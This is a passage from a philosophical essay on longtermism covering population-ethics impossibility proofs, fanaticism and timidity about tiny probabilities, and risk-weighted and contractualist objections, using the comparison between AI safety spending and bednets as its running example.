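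The next conflict involves three principles. Under *Anonymity*, two outcomes are equally good if they have the same number of people at each level of welfare, whoever those people are. *Same-Person Pareto* covers pairs of outcomes in which exactly the same people exist. One outcome is better if somebody is better off in it and nobody is worse off, and the two are equally good if everyone has the same welfare in both. *Transitivity* means that if one outcome is at least as good as a second, and the second is at least as good as a third, the first is at least as good as the third.

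Wilkinson proves the conflict with three people in each outcome. In this version of his table, 1 means a great life, 0 means an okay life, and a dash means the person never exists. Pia is alive now, and the other names are only labels.

| Outcome | Pia | Femi | Fay | Gus | Gia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPOF | 1 | 0 | 0 | – | – |
| OPGF | 0 | – | – | 1 | 1 |
| Rearranged OPGF | 1 | 1 | 0 | – | – |

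The last row has two great lives and one okay life, just like OPGF, so by anonymity the two are equally good. The last row has the same people as GPOF. Pia and Fay are each as well off in one as in the other, and Femi is better off in the last row, so by Same-Person Pareto the last row is better than GPOF. By transitivity, OPGF is better than GPOF. Anyone who denies this has to reject anonymity, Same-Person Pareto or transitivity.

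Critics would most naturally reject Anonymity, and Wilkinson accepts that they may be happy to do so. They think it matters that Pia exists whatever we choose, while Gus's existence depends on our choice.

### The proof without anonymity

Wilkinson's strongest result about outcomes replaces anonymity with *Same-Number Comparability*, which says that for any two outcomes with the same number of people, either one is better or they are equally good. The principle doesn't specify which, so it allows giving special weight to people who exist either way. The proof adds another possible person, Hal, and two more outcomes.

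| Outcome | Pia | Femi | Fay | Gus | Gia | Hal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPOF | 1 | 0 | 0 | – | – | – |
| OPGF | 0 | – | – | 1 | 1 | – |
| O\* | – | 1 | – | 0 | – | 0 |
| O\*\* | 1 | 0 | 1 | – | – | – |

If the critic is right and one person exists in both outcomes, lowering that person's life from great to okay is never an improvement, even if two different people with great lives replace two people with okay ones. This holds whoever that person is and whenever they live, because Same-Person Pareto does not depend on dates.

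1. Pia is the person in both GPOF and OPGF, and she is worse off in OPGF. So OPGF is not better than GPOF.
2. Gus is the person in both OPGF and O\*, and he is worse off in O\*. The other two people in each outcome have one great life and one okay life between them, so O\* doesn't even bring a gain for different people. O\* is not better than OPGF.
3. Femi is the person in both O\* and GPOF, and she is worse off in GPOF. Only one great life replaces an okay one, which is a smaller gain than the critic already considers insufficient. GPOF is not better than O\*.
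4. All these outcomes contain three people, so they are comparable. GPOF is therefore at least as good as OPGF, OPGF is at least as good as O\*, and O\* is at least as good as GPOF. By transitivity, all three are equally good.
5. Now give Fay a great life in GPOF, which produces O\*\*. By Same-Person Pareto, O\*\* is better than GPOF, so it is also better than O\*.
6. But going from O\* to O\*\* lowers Femi's life from great to okay and replaces two okay lives with two different great ones. This is exactly the change that the critic said could never be an improvement.

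The critic therefore has to reject Same-Number Comparability, Same-Person Pareto or transitivity. A critic who compares two outcomes by the welfare of the people who exist in both gets a cycle like Parfit's, in which GPOF is better than OPGF, OPGF is better than O\*, and O\* is better than GPOF.

Pure time preference conflicts with Same-Person Pareto because it makes the dates of people's lives matter. It also doesn't support the critic's position, because a large enough future population can still outweigh the discount.

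### Adding risk

Nobody can guarantee a great future, so Wilkinson defines *In-Principle Longtermism* as the claim that in at least one possible case, a chance of at most 1 in 1,000 of changing the future is better than a sure benefit to everyone alive. If the change happens, present people are no better off than if nobody had acted, and the future people are all different from those who would otherwise have existed. Wilkinson intends these conditions to favour critics, since in practice we can't be sure of benefiting everyone alive.

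Someone who accepts transitivity and agrees that OPGF is sometimes better can still reject In-Principle Longtermism by being timid. (Without timidity, a sequence of gambles, each slightly less likely to succeed but far better if it does, leads from a certain great future to a 1-in-1,000 chance of a fantastic one.)

Wilkinson also argues from what each person would prefer in advance. Suppose the same people will exist whatever we choose. We can give every future person a great life for certain, or give all of them a 1-in-1,000 chance of a fantastic life and otherwise an okay one. If an okay life is worth 0, a great life 1 and a fantastic life 2,000, the gamble has an expected value of 2 for each future person, compared with 1 for the great life, and it makes no difference to present people. By *Same-Person Ex Ante Pareto*, a prospect is better if it is better in expectation for some people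 and worse for none, provided that the same people exist either way. The gamble is therefore better than OPGF, and by transitivity it is better than GPOF if OPGF is. People don't have to value their own prospects at exactly their expected welfare for the argument to work, as long as they are not timid about their own lives.

The last argument doesn't assume that OPGF is better than GPOF. It combines anonymity with three other principles:

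- *Prospect Separability*: adding the same independent background events to two options doesn't change which is better.
- *Solipsist's Pareto*: if the same single person exists in two outcomes, the better outcome is the one where that person is better off.
- *Stochastic Dominance*: an option is better if it is at least as likely as another to reach every level of value, and more likely to reach some level.

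Separability, anonymity and Solipsist's Pareto together imply that the value of an outcome is a sum of the values of the lives in it. The previous section's example of the ancient Egyptians supports separability. The proof then adds a background event that is independent of our choice and could raise or lower the total by an enormous amount. If there are at least 1,001 times as many future people as present people, a suitable background makes the 1-in-1,000 gamble more likely than the sure benefit to reach any given level of value. Stochastic Dominance then implies that the gamble is better with the background, and separability implies that it is also better without it. The figure is 1,001 because a 1-in-1,000 chance of 1,001 great lives gives an expected gain of slightly more than one great life.

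A defender of an average view can avoid this argument by rejecting separability. But the view still ranks OPGF above GPOF, so its defender must still answer the arguments from timidity and from Ex Ante Pareto.

### When the number of people changes too

Most of these proofs compare populations of equal size, but real policies that affect many future lives also change how many people exist. Wilkinson adds a principle called *Benign Excellent Addition* to cover futures with larger populations, and therefore the prevention of extinction. Under this principle, if a change would improve an outcome without adding anyone, then making that change and also adding one extremely happy person doesn't make the outcome worse. Average-Total-Equality Dominance covers larger populations without this extra principle.

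Wilkinson considers the principle uncontroversial, but people who think that new happy lives are neutral, including many person-affecting theorists, have a reason to reject it. It closely resembles the first step of the attempted proof, at the end of the previous section, that adding a happy person makes the world better. Because the extension to extinction depends on this principle, it is less secure than the results for equal numbers.

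### Views that accept the cost

In *Person-affecting utilitarianism*, Ralf Bader defends a person-affecting view that falls between the narrow and wide versions. He argues that existing can't be better for someone than never existing, because in one of the two cases there is no life to compare. So outcomes with different numbers of people are not comparable. But if the numbers are equal, we can compare the lives in one outcome with those in the other, no matter whose they are. Bader ranks such outcomes by total welfare.

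The table shows how this view and five others compare the two outcomes. It also lists the principles each view rejects from Wilkinson's three results about outcomes.

| View | OPGF better, equal numbers? | OPGF better, more future people? | Principles rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | Yes | Yes | None |
| Average | Yes | Yes | None |
| Total prioritarian | Yes | Yes | Average-Total-Equality Dominance |
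| Bader | Yes | Not comparable | Average-Total-Equality Dominance |
| Narrow, different populations never comparable | Not comparable | Not comparable | Dominance, anonymity, Same-Number Comparability |
| Narrow, decided by people in both outcomes | No, it is worse | No, it is worse | Dominance, anonymity, transitivity |

Only the two narrow views support the critic in every case. Bader rejects Average-Total-Equality Dominance but still accepts that a great future can be better than a great present. Bader's view implies In-Principle Longtermism if we extend it to risk by using expected welfare.

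In practice, though, Bader's view may rule out longtermism, because real policies nearly always change the number of future people. Greaves and MacAskill dismiss both this view and the narrow view on which different populations are never comparable, arguing that so much incomparability makes them implausible. This incomparability is also a problem for near-term projects. A child saved by a bednet may have children and grandchildren, so distributing nets also changes the size and membership of future populations. If such outcomes are not comparable, neither nets nor AI safety makes the world better overall. To show that nets are better, a critic needs a reason to leave out those later effects.

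### How bad incomparability is

Wilkinson finds Same-Number Comparability far harder to deny than anonymity. But incomparability is common in population ethics. Bossert, Cato and Kamaga, in *The structure of critical sets*, trace it to the difficulty of deciding what makes a life valuable and of comparing the welfare of different people. A critic can reasonably doubt that we can always rank two populations that share no members, especially if their ways of life are very different.

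These difficulties justify less incomparability than the critic needs. If we couldn't compare the welfare of different people, we couldn't decide which of two living patients to treat either. And doubts about close or unfamiliar cases don't extend to every case. To block Wilkinson's proof while still claiming that OPGF is never better, the critic has to say that two outcomes are incomparable even when the only differences are that, in one of them, eight billion people each have one unit less welfare and 10¹⁴ others have a welfare of 12 instead of 2. It would be more natural to give extra weight to people who exist either way, but whatever fixed weight we choose, the gains to future people outweigh the losses to present people once the future population is large enough.

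Incomparability also helps the critic less than it seems to. If OPGF and GPOF are incomparable, GPOF isn't better, so the view doesn't support the original thought that benefiting present people makes things better. It leaves the choice to other considerations, such as duties to people alive now. This is still more defensible than a cycle, and someone who finds longtermism incredible might accept it. Wilkinson's proofs establish that certain beliefs are inconsistent, but not which one to give up. He suspects that rejecting longtermism has more serious drawbacks than accepting it, and he seems to be right when the populations are equal in size and the differences in welfare are very large.

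### From possible to true

In-Principle Longtermism requires only one possible case in which the future option is better, and that case can be as favourable as we like: the future can contain any number of people, and in the argument from Ex Ante Pareto a fantastic life can be thousands of times better than a great one. Longtermism is true only if we actually face such options in some of our most important decisions, so Tarsney's doubts about predicting long-run effects still matter to someone who accepts all of Wilkinson's principles. Thorstad argues in *The scope of longtermism* that the far future may determine the best option in fewer decisions than many longtermists suppose.

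The tyranny example at the start of this section shows how much the comparison depends on facts such as how long the regime would last. Preventing the tyranny did 400 times as much good as bednets because 10¹⁴ people would otherwise have lived under it. If the regime would have fallen after two centuries, with ten billion lives in each, only 20 billion people would have lived under it. The same $1 billion would then produce 200,000 units of welfare, less than a tenth of the 2.5 million it would produce if spent on bednets.

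## Handling tiny probabilities and aversion to risk

Someone can accept the total view and all of Greaves and MacAskill's figures and still prefer bednets to AI safety. Almost every comparison so far has multiplied the value of an outcome by its probability, and people can reasonably reject that rule. Greaves and MacAskill give the example of choosing between saving a thousand lives for certain and taking a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving a quintillion (10¹⁸). The gamble saves a million lives in expectation, but whoever takes it will almost certainly let a thousand people die for nothing. They accept that saving the thousand seems at least permissible.

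### Fifty thousand trades

Refusing such gambles creates a problem of its own. *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) illustrates it with a story. A dying man holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that has a 99.9% chance of giving him ten years. Each further swap multiplies the years by ten and the chance of getting them by 0.999, so each looks like an excellent deal. After 50,000 swaps, the man holds a ticket for 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years that has less than one chance in 10²¹ of working, and he dies that night.

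Any theory that ranks such gambles has to do one of three things.

- It can be *fanatical* and accept the whole series, so that a tiny chance of a large enough good beats any certain finite good. (Beckstead and Thomas call this recklessness.)
- It can be *timid* and reject some swap, however many years the devil adds to the new ticket.
- It can give up transitivity, so that each ticket is better than the one before but the last is not better than the first.

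Beckstead and Thomas don't favour the third option, giving up transitivity, but they think their paradox is a fair reason to take it more seriously. A critic of longtermism who took this option could also reject Wilkinson's proofs, which rely on transitivity. The usual objection is that someone with intransitive preferences is easy to exploit. If he prefers each ticket to the one before and the first to the last, he will pay a little for every swap and then pay again to return to the first ticket.

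### The costs of timidity

Suppose that a raffle offers a 10% chance of saving 1,000 lives. A timid theory might hold that no increase in the prize could make up for cutting that chance to 9.9%. Now suppose that the raffle changes in steps. After the first step, a winning ticket saves 10,000 people, unless the machinery fails, which has a 1% chance of happening and means that the ticket saves 999. After the second, it saves 100,000, or 998 if the machinery fails. Each step makes the likely result of winning ten times better and risks at most one more death. After a thousand steps, the raffle offers a 9.9% chance of saving 10¹⁰⁰³ people and otherwise saves nobody. If every step is an improvement, the timid theory is wrong about this raffle.

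Timidity can also make our choices depend on places we can't affect. Suppose that another galaxy will contain *n* people with probability *p*, whatever we do. One option creates *n* people here with a tiny probability *q*, and only if the other galaxy is empty. The other option creates a trillion times as many people here, with a probability more than a trillion times as large, but only if the other galaxy is inhabited. The second option seems clearly better. But if we count the people in both galaxies, the first option gives a probability of *p* + *q* that at least *n* people exist, while the second gives a probability of only *p*. On a timid theory, this slight drop in probability outweighs any increase in numbers in some cases.

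In *On two arguments for Fanaticism*, Russell (2021) is not persuaded by this argument. It relies on the general principle that things we can't affect should never change how we rank our options, and Russell shows that this principle is also inconsistent with fanaticism. A restricted version of the principle can still support fanaticism, but it is harder to see why we should accept only that version.

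### The costs of fanaticism

*Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value* (Kosonen 2022) describes a bargain between Satan and someone who maximises expected value. Satan will toss a coin. If it lands heads, he will create an unimaginable number of happy planets. If it lands tails, everyone on Earth will suffer excruciating pain for fifty years. He will repeat the offer every fifty years, up to 20 million times. The coin is so biased that the chance of even one head in a billion years is smaller than anyone could write out in full. If Satan promises enough planets, the maximiser accepts every time.

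Beckstead and Thomas add a more formal problem. If fanaticism is true, then for any prize there is a second prize so large that a half chance of it is better than getting the first for certain, a third so large that a quarter chance of it is better than getting the second for certain, and so on. A gamble that combines all these chances is better than every prize it can yield, so whatever a player won, she would give it up to play again.

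Fanatics will also find it hard to avoid an obsession with infinity. If a tiny chance of a long enough finite life beats any certain finite life, the same chance of an infinite life must too. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a future society that has reached the limits of technology and is almost sure that infinite value is impossible. If that society were fanatical, it would spend nearly everything on looking for infinite value instead of building a finite utopia, and would continue until it was completely certain of failure. For now, the obsession might change little in practice, since helping our descendants survive and flourish is plausibly also the best route to infinite value.

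Greaves and MacAskill tentatively side with expected value, partly because psychologists have found that people handle very small probabilities badly. This finding weakens the intuition against the gamble, but it doesn't resolve the formal problem with fanaticism.

### Ignoring probabilities below a threshold

The oldest way to avoid fanaticism is to treat very small probabilities as zero, which the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli proposed in 1714. Condorcet later suggested a threshold of 1 in 144,768, or about 7 × 10⁻⁶, and Émile Borel suggested one in a million for ordinary human affairs. The philosopher Bradley Monton puts it at 5 × 10⁻¹⁶, or one in two quadrillion.

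The table applies these thresholds to the chance that a given sum prevents extinction, or something as bad, using Greaves and MacAskill's estimates.

| Spending | Chance of making the difference | Condorcet | Borel | Monton |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety, $1 billion | 10⁻⁵ | Counts | Counts | Counts |
| Pandemic preparedness, $250 billion | 4.5 × 10⁻⁷ | Ignored | Ignored | Counts |
| Finding the remaining large asteroids, $1.2 billion | 3.3 × 10⁻¹² | Ignored | Ignored | Counts |
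| AI safety, $10,000 | 10⁻¹⁰ | Ignored | Ignored | Counts |
| Asteroid detection, $10,000 | 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁷ | Ignored | Ignored | Ignored |

(The 2021 working paper has $10 billion where the table has $1 billion for AI safety, which would make a $10,000 gift's chance one in 100 billion. But the paper itself gives one in ten billion for the gift, and it uses $1 billion elsewhere, as does the Global Priorities Institute's summary.)

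Under Borel's threshold, a gift to AI safety is worth making only if it is at least $100 million, while under Monton's, five cents is enough. Under Condorcet's and Borel's thresholds, even a whole society should not spend money on preventing pandemics or asteroid impacts for the sake of the far future.

Greaves and MacAskill think the worry about fanaticism has little force for society as a whole. Cycling 35 miles or driving 500 carries about a one-in-a-million risk of death, and nobody calls it fanatical to wear a helmet or a seat belt. A society that spends $1 billion on AI safety has ten times that chance of averting a catastrophe. They find the case of a single donor with a one-in-ten-billion chance less clear. Their closest everyday parallel is wearing a seat belt for a one-mile drive, which lowers the risk of death by about one in a billion, and they suspect that people do this for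 other reasons.

### Counting gifts singly or together

A government that spends $1 billion on AI safety clears Borel's threshold. If 100,000 donors instead give $10,000 each to the same projects, each donor falls far below it, although the total money and the effect are the same. Bentham's Bulldog makes a similar point with a button that slightly benefits whoever presses it but has a one-in-8-billion chance of destroying the Earth. If eight billion people each ignore that chance and press the button, the Earth has only a 37% chance of surviving.

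*Tiny probabilities and the value of the far future* (Kosonen 2023) argues that ignoring small probabilities does not undermine longtermism. Part of the argument considers whether a person should look at what everyone's contributions could achieve together. It is hard to decide which acts to combine. In *Pascal's Mugging*, a stranger promises to use magic to give you a thousand quadrillion happy days for a little money. If we could freely combine the chances from separate acts, a million victims might together have a good reason to pay.

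However, the chances don't add up in the mugging. The stranger either has magical powers or does not, so a million payments are hardly more likely to work than one. The chances from gifts to AI safety do add up, at least until returns diminish, which seems a good reason to assess donations together without also paying muggers. But assessing them together helps only if other people give, and even a hundred donors giving $10,000 each lower the risk by 10⁻⁸ in total, still far below Borel's threshold.

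Bentham's Bulldog goes further and argues that we shouldn't care about our own chance of making a difference. Suppose you roll a three-sided die. You can save 300 people whatever it shows, or save 1,000 if it shows one and nobody otherwise. Either way, Bob will save 300 people if it shows two and 600 if it shows three. If you choose the safe option, the total saved is equally likely to be 300, 600 or 900. If you gamble, it is equally likely to be 300, 600 or 1,000. The gamble is better for the world, although it leaves you with a two-thirds chance of saving nobody yourself.

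This is a strong argument against judging an altruistic act only by the difference it makes. Someone who accepts it can still distrust tiny probabilities, but has to apply that distrust to how the world might go.

### Ignoring the tails

Ignoring every outcome whose probability is below some threshold has a further problem, because we can divide outcomes as finely as we like. Ten years of happy life could go in countless slightly different ways, each with a probability below the threshold. If we ignored all of them, a 50% chance of ten happy years would be worth nothing.

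*Tail discounting* avoids this by ranking the possible outcomes from worst to best and ignoring a small fraction at each end, except to break ties. Suppose we ignore the worst and the best one in a million, and the risk of extinction is 0.1%. Extinction keeps nearly all its probability after the trimming, even if it is the worst outcome. A gift that lowers the risk by one in ten billion lowers the trimmed probability by almost exactly the same amount, so it counts in full. Because tail discounting doesn't ignore small changes in the probability of outcomes outside the tails, Bentham's Bulldog concludes that it leaves the case for longtermism intact.

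Ignoring tiny probabilities does exclude some of the largest futures. Greaves and MacAskill's low estimate can rest on a one-in-a-billion chance of settling the Solar System, which this rule would exclude. It would keep the 0.1% credence behind their main estimate. It would also keep their restricted estimate, on which AI safety already does more good than bed nets.

Tail discounting is still timid, in an odd way. With a threshold of one in a million, the dying man would accept the devil's first 13,808 swaps and refuse the next, however large a finite number of extra years it offered. At probabilities just above the threshold, he would still give up any certain finite good for a large enough prize. Beckstead and Thomas doubt that any threshold could rule out all the objectionable long shots and nothing else.

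Another objection, which Kosonen considers especially hard to answer, is that ignoring small probabilities leaves a person open to exploitation. Suppose you ignore probabilities below one in a million, and you hold a ticket that gives a 1.5-in-a-million chance of saving a trillion people if a coin lands heads. Before the toss, the ticket's overall chance is 0.75 in a million, so you would pay to swap it for one that saves a single person on heads. If the coin lands heads, the original ticket's chance rises above the threshold, and you would pay to swap back.

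### An upper limit on value

A theory can also be timid by setting an upper limit on how good an outcome can be. The devil's later tickets then add almost no value, because the prizes on the earlier ones are already close to the limit.

The effect on longtermism depends on what the limit applies to. If it applies to the good that a single act can do, nets are a better choice than AI safety when the limit is worth less than 25 billion lives. This is the same break-even figure as for a fixed value of survival.

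A limit on the value of the whole world can instead strengthen the case for reducing extinction risk. Suppose again that 10¹⁴ people will follow if humanity survives. If everyone has the same welfare and the extinction risk is 0.1%, the earlier variable-value view, with its ceiling of 10¹², implies that spending on AI safety does about 40,000 times as much good as spending on nets, compared with 4,000 times with no limit. If humanity survives, the world will almost reach its maximum value and a life saved today will add very little, so the nets' benefit comes mostly from the 0.1% chance that humanity dies out.

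Bentham's Bulldog likewise expects that an upper limit would not change longtermist priorities much, because a civilisation that lasts long enough will probably come close to the limit. But such a limit also wrongly implies that saving a child is nearly worthless if trillions of happy people will live later.

Beckstead and Thomas describe a utopia whose historians can't quite rule out that the past was secretly horrible. If value has an upper limit, helping a few people only if the past was horrible may be better than helping everyone if it wasn't. This is because, if the past was as good as it seems, the world is already near the maximum value and even a benefit to everyone adds very little.

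Kosonen shows that combining a limit on value with the total view can also lead us to choose prospects that are worse for some people and better for nobody. Suppose that each of a trillion people can have either a welfare of 10 for certain or a gamble in which one coin toss gives everyone 21 or everyone 0. If people value their own prospects at their expected welfare, they all prefer the gamble. But if the value of 10¹³ total welfare is already close to the limit, the gamble nearly halves the expected value of the world, so the theory favours the certain option even though everyone prefers the gamble.

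A limit on how bad things can get is even less plausible than a limit on how good they can get. The thousandth year of torture seems as bad as the first, and a billion more victims matter however many there already are. Without a limit on badness, preventing vast suffering in the far future could still outweigh everything else.

### Giving more weight to worse outcomes

Many people would rather save 40 lives for certain than take a coin toss that saves 100 or none. They need not think that the hundredth life matters less than the first. They may simply care more about what happens if things go badly. The philosopher Lara Buchak developed *risk-weighted expected utility* for people like this. Rank the possible outcomes from the worst, *x*₁, to the best, *x*ₙ, and let *u* measure how good each one is. The value of an option is then

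$$u(x_1)+\sum_{i=2}^{n} r(P_i)\,[u(x_i)-u(x_{i-1})],$$

where *Pᵢ* is the probability of getting *xᵢ* or something better. The calculation starts from the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement, weighted by a function *r* of the probability of getting at least that much. If *r*(*p*) = *p*, the result is ordinary expected value. If *r*(*p*) = *p*², the coin toss is worth 0.25 × 100 = 25 lives, so saving the 40 is better.

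With the same function, Greaves and MacAskill's one-in-a-trillion gamble is worth a millionth of a life. But the theory doesn't rule out fanaticism, as Beckstead and Thomas point out. If the prize is more than 10²⁷ lives, the gamble again beats saving a thousand lives for certain. Only an upper limit on *u*, or a function that treats small enough probabilities as practically zero, prevents this.

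Buchak applies the theory to charitable giving and argues that risk aversion can be a good reason to divide money between charities. Suppose two charities are trying rival methods, exactly one of which will work, and each is equally likely to be the right one. Your whole donation would save ten lives if it went to the charity with the right method. Giving everything to one charity is worth 2.5 lives if *r*(*p*) = *p*², while splitting the money saves five for certain. Buchak also argues that attitudes to risk can affect the choice between a small certain good and a large unlikely one.

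When we apply the theory to how the whole world goes, it gives a benefit more weight if things would otherwise go badly. Greaves and MacAskill therefore claim that risk aversion strengthens their case, since longtermist projects mostly aim to prevent catastrophes. If humanity has a 99.9% chance of a good future and otherwise goes extinct, weighting the good future by the square of its probability, instead of the probability itself, roughly doubles the value of a small reduction in extinction risk.

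### Whether risk aversion favours extinction

The philosopher Richard Pettigrew argues that if we accept longtermists' assumptions about value but choose in a risk-averse way, we may have to hasten human extinction instead of preventing it. His argument relies on the possibility of a long and miserable future, which would be far worse than extinction.

Suppose that extinction has a value of 0, and that survival would lead to one of three futures.

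| Future | Value | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Flourishing | 1 | 10% |
| Mediocre | Just above 0 | 88% |
| Lasting misery | −1 | 2% |

The expected value of survival is about 0.08, so survival is better than extinction. But if *r*(*p*) = *p*², its risk-weighted value is

$$-1 + 0.98^2 + 0.10^2 \approx -0.03,$$

and extinction is better. Someone who accepted these figures would oppose even a small reduction in extinction risk. With the chance of flourishing held at 10%, survival is better than extinction only if the chance of lasting misery is below about 0.5%. On expected value, it could be as high as 10%.

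Greaves and MacAskill's claim about risk aversion fits a world where nothing much worse than extinction could happen. Pettigrew does not share that assumption and takes seriously the possibility of a future worse than no future at all. This possibility is hard to dismiss, since Greaves and MacAskill themselves describe regimes that AI could make permanent, and life under one of them might be worse than not existing.

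The result also depends on how likely a very good future is. If the 88% chance of a mediocre future were added to the chance of flourishing, making it 98%, the risk-weighted value of survival would rise to 0.92, despite the 2% chance of misery. If flourishing stayed at 10% but misery were impossible, survival would be better than extinction, but its risk-weighted value would be only 0.01, compared with an expected value of 0.1. So when a great future is unlikely, risk aversion can weaken the case for preventing extinction even if there is no danger of misery.

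People can reasonably disagree about how risk-averse to be on behalf of others. Buchak argues that when we choose for people whose attitudes to risk we don't know, we should assume the most cautious attitude that is still reasonable. If this principle applies to future generations, the square function may not be too cautious. But the principle is demanding when applied to the survival of humanity, because it means choosing by the most cautious reasonable attitude even for everyone who would gladly take the risk of being born.

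Even on Pettigrew's assumptions, the far future can matter most. In the example, if the chance of lasting misery falls from 2% to 1% and the chance of a mediocre future rises by the same amount, the risk-weighted value rises by about 0.02, twice the gain in expected value. A risk-averse longtermist who accepts the figures in the table should therefore fund work against permanent tyranny rather than work that only prevents extinction.

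## Moving from what is best to what one ought to do

If funding AI safety is better than funding bednets on every test so far, *consequentialism* implies that we have a duty to fund it, since on that view an act is right when no alternative has better consequences. Most people think morality contains more than this. *Side-constraints* forbid some acts even when they would do the most good, such as killing one patient to give her organs to five others. *Prerogatives* let us do less than the most good when doing the most good would require a large sacrifice from us. Either could make deontic strong longtermism false even if the axiological version is true.

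### The stakes-sensitivity argument

Greaves and MacAskill try to get from value to duty without assuming consequentialism. Their argument has two premises:

1. One ought to choose a near-best option when a great deal of value is at stake, no serious side-constraints apply and the personal prerogatives are comparatively minor.
2. The most important decisions facing people today meet all three conditions.

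So in those decisions we ought to choose a near-best option. If axiological strong longtermism is true, that means an option that is near-best for the far future.

A non-consequentialist can accept the first premise without giving up much. It is compatible with the view that torture is wrong whatever is at stake, and that a parent may always save their own child. It requires only that lesser considerations give way when the stakes are high enough. Kant notoriously held that one must not lie even to save a friend's life, and critics usually object that he ignored the stakes. In wartime, ordinary prerogatives to enjoy luxuries, live with one's family and avoid serious danger plausibly lapse. Greaves and MacAskill also point out that the premise is close to Peter Singer's principle that we ought to prevent very bad things when we can do so without sacrificing anything morally significant.

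The condition about side-constraints is meant to rule out atrocities. Suppose the Terror of the French Revolution helped bring about liberal democracy. Greaves and MacAskill deny that strong longtermism would then justify the Terror, because constraints this serious may be almost absolute, and because there is nearly always another way to achieve a similar good. The second reason is a historical claim that could be false in a particular case, so the first has to be sufficient on its own.

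The second premise is most plausible for someone who has already decided how much to give, or who is choosing a career. Giving to one organisation instead of another violates nobody's rights and costs the donor nothing extra. Greaves and MacAskill find it less clear that the premise holds for decisions about how much to give to charity, or how much a society should spend on the future. They say the stakes are high "at least" on their main and low estimates of 10²⁴ and 10¹⁸ future lives. With 10¹⁴ lives, the premise depends on AI safety alone.

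### Large stakes made of small claims

The philosopher T. M. Scanlon imagines that Jones is trapped under equipment at a television station, suffering painful electric shocks. Freeing him would interrupt the broadcast of a World Cup match. Many people think we ought to free him, no matter how many viewers would miss the game.

In *Staking Our Future*, Mogensen uses this case against the principle that high stakes override other considerations. With enough viewers, their combined enjoyment is worth more than Jones's relief. The stakes can be as high as we like, and the rescuer gives up nothing, yet we ought not to choose the best option. Greaves and MacAskill could count Jones's claim to rescue as a serious side-constraint. But a child who will die of malaria seems to have such a claim too, which would cast doubt on their second premise.

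Someone might reply that freeing Jones is the better outcome, since no number of people watching football can outweigh an hour of agony. Mogensen answers that it is better to spare a large group a slightly milder pain than to spare Jones his, better still to spare an even larger group something slightly milder than that, and so on until the harm is only a missed match. If "better than" is transitive, sparing enough viewers a missed match is better than sparing Jones his agony.

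The same steps don't show that we ought to leave him there, because "ought to be chosen over" may not be transitive, as Thomas also holds. Suppose a train is heading for five people. You ought to divert it towards one woman, whom it will kill, rather than let it kill the five. You ought to let it kill the five rather than push her into its path to stop it, even if she would survive with terrible injuries. But it isn't true that you ought to divert the train rather than push her, since pushing her is better for her and worse for nobody.

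Scanlon's own theory, *contractualism*, explains why Jones comes first. An act is right if it follows a principle that nobody could reasonably reject. People can object only on their own behalf, and we compare their objections one at a time. No viewer has an objection as strong as Jones's. *Partially aggregative* views let us add up claims, but only if they are similar in strength to the claim they compete with. Ten people facing paralysis can outweigh one facing death, but no number of people with headaches can.

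Curran (*Longtermism and aggregation*, 2025) argues that both kinds of view conflict with longtermism, even if future people have the same kind of claims on us as people alive now. Heikkinen (*Strong longtermism and the challenge from anti-aggregative moral views*, 2022) reaches a similar conclusion. Longtermist projects mostly get their expected value by giving each of a vast number of people a tiny chance of a benefit.

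To see the conflict, suppose that a bednet costs $5 and protects one person. A billion dollars would then protect 200 million people and save 250,000 of them. By Greaves and MacAskill's figures, spending the same amount on AI safety would lower the risk of extinction by 1 in 100,000.

| $1 billion spent on | Nets | AI safety |
|---|---|---|
| People who might benefit | 200 million | 10¹⁴ |
| Expected lives saved | 250,000 | 1 billion |
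| Each person's claim, judged by prospects | 1 in 800 | At most 1 in 100,000 |
| Strongest claims, judged by outcomes | Nearly certain rescue | At most 1 in 100,000 |

A contractualist who judges by prospects measures a person's claim by how much the spending improves their expected well-being. Someone who sleeps under a net has a claim at least 125 times stronger than that of any future person, so this contractualist buys nets, even though AI safety saves 4,000 times as many lives in expectation.

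On a partially aggregative view, weaker claims count only if they are close enough in strength to the stronger ones. Under Curran's test, a weaker claim counts if you could permissibly refuse to bear the smaller harm to spare someone else the larger one. For example, Harry sees a child choking on the far side of a dangerous road. He ought to cross despite a tiny risk that a car will kill him, so tiny risks of death don't count against a likely death. The test gives a less clear answer about nets, because it is harder to say whether you must accept a 1-in-100,000 risk of death to spare a stranger a 1-in-800 risk.

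The gap between the claims also changes with the amount spent and the level of danger. A gift of $10,000 still gives each of 2,000 net users a 1-in-800 chance, but spent on AI safety it gives each future person only one chance in ten billion. In the other direction, suppose the risk from AI is 20% and $1 billion still removes a hundredth of it. Each person's chance is then 1 in 500, which is a stronger claim than a net user's. Curran replies to a similar objection that the initial level of risk matters little, because we have so little control over the far future. That is true of small donors, but whether it is true of a billion-dollar programme is exactly what people disagree about. (The eight billion people alive today would have the same 1-in-500 claim, so a contractualist who funded AI safety for this reason would not need to be a longtermist.)

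### Judging claims by outcomes

Judging claims by people's prospects also causes trouble for near-term charity. If a $1 billion treatment would certainly save one patient, her claim would be 800 times stronger than a bed-net user's, so a strict contractualist would treat her and leave 250,000 other people to die. Mogensen thinks nobody should take seriously a view on which we should save one identified person rather than vaccinate a whole population, even if the vaccine would save trillions of people. He concludes that the small size of each person's claim is not the main obstacle to deontic longtermism.

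Heikkinen avoids this result by following the philosopher Johann Frick, who holds that the strongest individual claim is only part of what makes an act right. But Heikkinen then has to assume that the longtermist option does not have an overwhelming advantage in expected value, and Greaves and MacAskill think it does.

We can also avoid it by looking at the people who would in fact gain or lose, whoever they are. Malaria deaths are mostly independent of one another, so we can be almost sure that the nets will save about 250,000 people. Each of them has a claim of nearly full strength, even though nobody can name them in advance. Contractualists can accept saving the greater number, so on this approach providing the nets is better than treating the single patient.

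Curran argues that AI safety doesn't gain in the same way, even though it saves a billion lives in expectation, because people share the risk. The catastrophe either kills everyone or doesn't happen, so the spending doesn't save exactly a billion people in any outcome. Instead, each of 10¹⁴ possible victims has a claim discounted to 1/100,000 of its full strength. When we judge by outcomes, the gap between the strongest claims on each side therefore grows from 125-fold to almost 100,000-fold.

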